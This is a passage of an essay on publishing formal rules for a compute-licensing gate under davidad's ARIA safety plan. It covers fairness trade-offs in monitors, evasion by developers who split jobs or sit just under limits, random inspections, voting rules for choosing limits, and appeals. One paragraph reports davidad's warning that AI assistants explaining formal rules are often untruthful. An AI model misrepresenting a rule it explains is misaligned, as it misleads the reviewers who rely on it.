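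The designers can equalise the false alarms, but then something else becomes unequal. The table shows what can happen in B when the figures for A stay fixed.

| What is equal in both countries | What differs | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | Innocent companies accused | 2.2% | 8.6% |
| FNR and FPR | Accused companies that are guilty | 80% | 94% |
| PPV and FPR | Guilty companies missed | 20% | 79% |

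Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2016. In the same year, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Suppose a score means the same in both groups, so that 30% of the people who score 30% in either group turn out to be guilty. The average score then cannot be equal across the groups for both the guilty and the innocent, unless the groups have equal rates of guilt or the score predicts perfectly.

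Both results came out of a dispute over a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. According to Beyer, ProPublica journalists reported that the program flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones, and more often mislabelled white offenders as low risk. The program's maker defended it by a different standard, arguing that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups.

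An operator could turn any row of the table into a specification and prove, for some model of the two countries, that the monitor meets it. The proof would not help anyone choose between the rows. An innocent company in B would object to the first row, while a state worried about secret projects would be unlikely to accept the third, under which the monitor would miss 79% of B's violations.

The parties may not agree on the 10% and 30% figures. Ngozi Okidegbe, a law professor whose work Beyer describes, points out that the risk programs courts use rely on data from the police and the courts. Similarly, if inspectors visit companies in B three times as often, they may find three times as many violations there even if the true rates are equal.

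A gate that only counts operations makes no predictions, so it has no false alarms of this kind. This makes it easier to defend as fair, although whoever sets *L* still decides which companies need a licence.

### What outsiders can do with a public rule

Publishing the rule helps outsiders find favouritism written into it. They can search the text for a clause such as "unless the job belongs to company 17". They can also apply the rule to a list of jobs, swap two companies' names throughout the list, and apply the rule again. If the rule treats the companies alike, their decisions will swap too. Outsiders could ask the operator to prove this for every pair of companies and every list. However, self-licensing would pass this test because the gate accepts any properly signed licence, regardless of whose name is on it.

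Outsiders can also calculate in advance who will suffer from the rule's mistakes. Anyone who had the averaging formula could have worked out the student's false debt before the department sent any notices. If a monitor makes predictions, outsiders should ask for records of what later investigations found as well as the code, because nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate without knowing which of the accused companies were innocent.

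A fixed public text also limits what the operator can do later. If the gate stops an unlicensed job at 0.9 × *L*, the job's owner can use the published rule to show that the operator has broken it. Without a public text, the operator could say that the limit had always been lower for that kind of job.

#### Who can read the rule

All of this depends on people who can read formal rules. In a Q&A attached to the 2022 plan, davidad asks why designers should not skip the formal statement and rely directly on the informal judgement people would need to assess it anyway. davidad answers that this judgement is unreliable, and gives several reasons to hope that people can learn to understand formal descriptions. The best descriptions may be surprisingly short. Programmers already review enormous amounts of exact text. At Google, for example, at least three people have checked each of the several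 billion lines of code. AI assistants could also explain a rule, but davidad warns that they are often untruthful and that reading their output is no substitute for understanding the rule.

The comparison with Google is the weakest of these answers. Google's reviewers want the code to work, and customers complain when it doesn't. An operator, however, may want its reviewers to overlook something, and a company that never applied for a licence will not notice that the rule was against it. The hope that rules will be short is more reasonable for the cluster gate, whose rule takes one sentence, provided that readers also study the definition of "training job". A rival state could choose its own AI assistants, but even the best model tested in *LeanReviewBench* misjudged about one formal statement in six.

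Code can be easier to read when it follows the structure of the law it implements. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a programming language for the French tax code. Its designers try to follow the law section by section and clause by clause, rather than only calculate the same tax. A tax lawyer could then compare a clause with its code without having to understand the whole program.

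Many people do not know even the simple rules that apply to them. Queensland, Australia, changed its speeding penalties in July 2022, after months of press coverage. *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* (Gauriot and Wisniewska, 2026) cites a government survey which found that, a year later, 66.7% of drivers could not identify the new lowest speeding bracket. A rival state can pay experts to study the gate's rule, but the public would depend on journalists, campaigners and academics to read it for them.

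### Rules that evaders can read

People who want to get around a public rule can also read it. Barry, Hatfield and Kominers expect that if an algorithm tailored laws to each person, people would disguise their characteristics to get better treatment. They add that a democratic society's duty to be transparent may make it harder for regulators to respond.

Speed cameras offer some evidence about how people behave when they can learn where enforcement begins. Cameras in Washington, DC, issue fines only to drivers who exceed the limit by more than 11 miles per hour. *Data Enforced* (2021) examines a road with a limit of 50, where fines start above 61. A year after enforcement began, 99% of drivers were at or below 61, but their average speed was 50. Most drivers had evidently not sped up to just below the threshold for fines. This evidence comes from only one road. Drivers also gain only a few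 minutes by going faster, whereas a developer may gain a great deal by training with 0.99 × *L* instead of 0.5 × *L*.

A developer who trains a model with 0.99 × *L*, just under the published limit *L*, is obeying the rule. If that model is dangerous, then *L* is too high, and lowering it would be a better fix than hiding it. Publication does more damage when the rule relies on an indirect sign of danger, such as the wording of a research plan, because developers can change the wording without making the research safer.

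The Queensland reform suggests that evasion depends heavily on how well the authorities can observe people. The reform raised the penalty for driving 11 or 12 kilometres per hour over the limit from one point to three, and 12 points within three years can lead to a suspended licence. The fine goes to the car's registered owner, who can name somebody else as the driver. Gauriot and Wisniewska found that after the change, more owners named somebody else when a mobile camera had caught the car, since these cameras may photograph it from behind. They found no such increase for fixed cameras, which photograph the driver from the front.

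Gauriot and Wisniewska studied the effect of harsher penalties, not of publishing the rule, so their results cannot show what would have happened under a secret rule. But the rule was equally public at both kinds of camera, and owners shifted more blame only where the picture left room for doubt. A gate's operator may therefore gain more from confirming who really owns each job than from hiding the rule, especially if companies can submit jobs through shell companies.

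#### Publishing part of the rule

The operator could publish what it forbids but keep its detection methods secret. How much outsiders lose depends on which part of those methods is secret. If the alarm threshold is secret, an honest company cannot tell how to avoid triggering the alarm. The operator could also quietly set a lower threshold for a rival, unless it must prove cryptographically that the same secret threshold applies to everyone.

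Random inspections need much less secrecy. The operator can publish the rule, the share of jobs that inspectors will examine and the method of choosing them, so that only the result of each draw is unknown beforehand. If inspectors examine 5% of jobs, a developer who splits a forbidden run into ten jobs has about a 40% chance of being inspected at least once. If they examine 20%, the chance is about 89%. The plan by davidad already uses a public source of random numbers that anyone can verify. If the same kind of source chose the jobs after developers had submitted them, the operator could not exempt developers it favoured. Random inspections work only if inspectors can recognise a violation.

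If evaders could use a monitor's detection rules to fool it, the operator could publish each version of the rules a year after replacing it. Outsiders could then check whether the monitor had flagged companies from one country too often, while evaders would learn only how to beat an old version. But a company wrongly shut out would have to wait for its evidence and might go out of business first. The delay is therefore acceptable only if an independent body can see the current rules and overturn decisions in the meantime.

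### Choosing a rule together

Outsiders could also help write the rule. In her 2026 thesis for the ARIA programme, Ammann writes that specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk. She hopes they will come "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". The programme offered £3.4 million for work on such social questions and chose six teams. Their projects cover AI that follows the law, better formal models of society, governance of AI research organisations, verification that protects privacy, ways to combine safety preferences, and public deliberation about specifications.

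Markus Brill, who leads the project on aggregating preferences, and his co-authors study when a society should refuse its consent to an option (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*). Each voter says how good each option is and which options are acceptable. The paper gives three grounds for excluding an option: too few voters accept it, it harms a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists.

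To protect minorities, they adapt a voting rule from the 1980s. A group *S* of |*S*| voters, out of *n* in total, can block an option if none of them accepts it and they all prefer more than a share 1 − |*S*|/*n* of the options to it. Suppose ten states are choosing among ten licensing rules, and seven of them accept a rule that lets the operator license itself. A simple majority vote would allow it. But if the other three reject it and all rank it last, they prefer nine of the ten rules to it, which is above the 70% threshold for a group of three, so they can block it.

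The protection depends on who draws up the list of rules. Suppose the operator adds ten rules that everyone ranks below self-licensing. The three states then prefer only nine of the 20 rules to it, or 45%, and can no longer block it on this ground. The third ground may still exclude it, for example if everyone accepts one of the other nine rules. Dong and colleagues also tested their methods on five datasets, including political elections and ethical judgements about AI, and found that methods which can violate one of the principles in theory did so in practice. None of this tests how rival states would behave if they could lie about their preferences or leave the negotiations.

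*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), which has no apparent link to ARIA, studies how to find an arrangement that all parties accept, or establish that none exists, when each party will say only yes or no to each proposal. It tries to use as few questions as possible. Mixing two options at random sometimes helps. Suppose rule 1 refuses 10% of lawful jobs and misses 1% of dangerous ones, while rule 2 refuses 2% and misses 5%. One state will accept at most 7% refusals and another at most 3% misses, so the first rejects rule 1 and the second rejects rule 2. If the gate applies each rule to a random half of the jobs, it refuses 6% and misses 3%, which both states can accept. However, a state that believes one missed job could be a catastrophe would probably not accept an average.

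Under davidad's plan, a bargaining procedure chooses a policy that can't be changed to make one party better off without making another worse off. This is a weak guarantee of fairness. If two companies divide 100 units of computing power, a split of 100 to 0 meets this condition just as well as 50 to 50. The plan would also guarantee everyone a minimum, such as enough resources to keep their previous standard of living, but this doesn't determine how the rest is divided.

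Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that the public should have a say much earlier, starting with whether to build the system at all. They also want people to decide democratically how much weight each group's preferences receive. If the states in the example voted in proportion to their computing power, the three that objected might have too few votes to block anything.

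### Knowing, contesting and agreeing

A company that has read a rule and knows what is wrong with it may still be unable to get it changed. In Robodebt, recipients challenged their debts and tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, yet the scheme continued for years, until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. It ended only after the Federal Court had found the method unlawful. The New Daily reports that the royal commission also heard that officials ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality.

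To contest the gate's rule effectively, a company needs a body that the operator does not control and whose decision applies to everyone in the same position. The company must also be able to afford the challenge. Hartzog and colleagues point out that an automated system can accuse people at almost no cost, while each of them must spend their own time on a defence. Harry Surden, who moderated the conference session where the speeding experiment was presented, concluded from automatic copyright takedowns on YouTube that appealing should be as easy as accusing someone. The gate could help by including in each refusal the clause it applied and the numbers it used.

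A right of appeal is different from consent to the rule. A foreign company might read the rule, appeal against a refusal and win, although its government had no part in choosing *L*. A government might also sign a treaty containing a formal rule that none of its ministers understood. Its consent would mean more if it had tried the rule on its own companies' jobs before signing, and if it could refuse without losing access to chips. Consent may also become outdated as computers improve and an old limit begins to catch ordinary businesses. If the rule expired every few years unless the states renewed it, they would have to decide each time whether they still accepted it.
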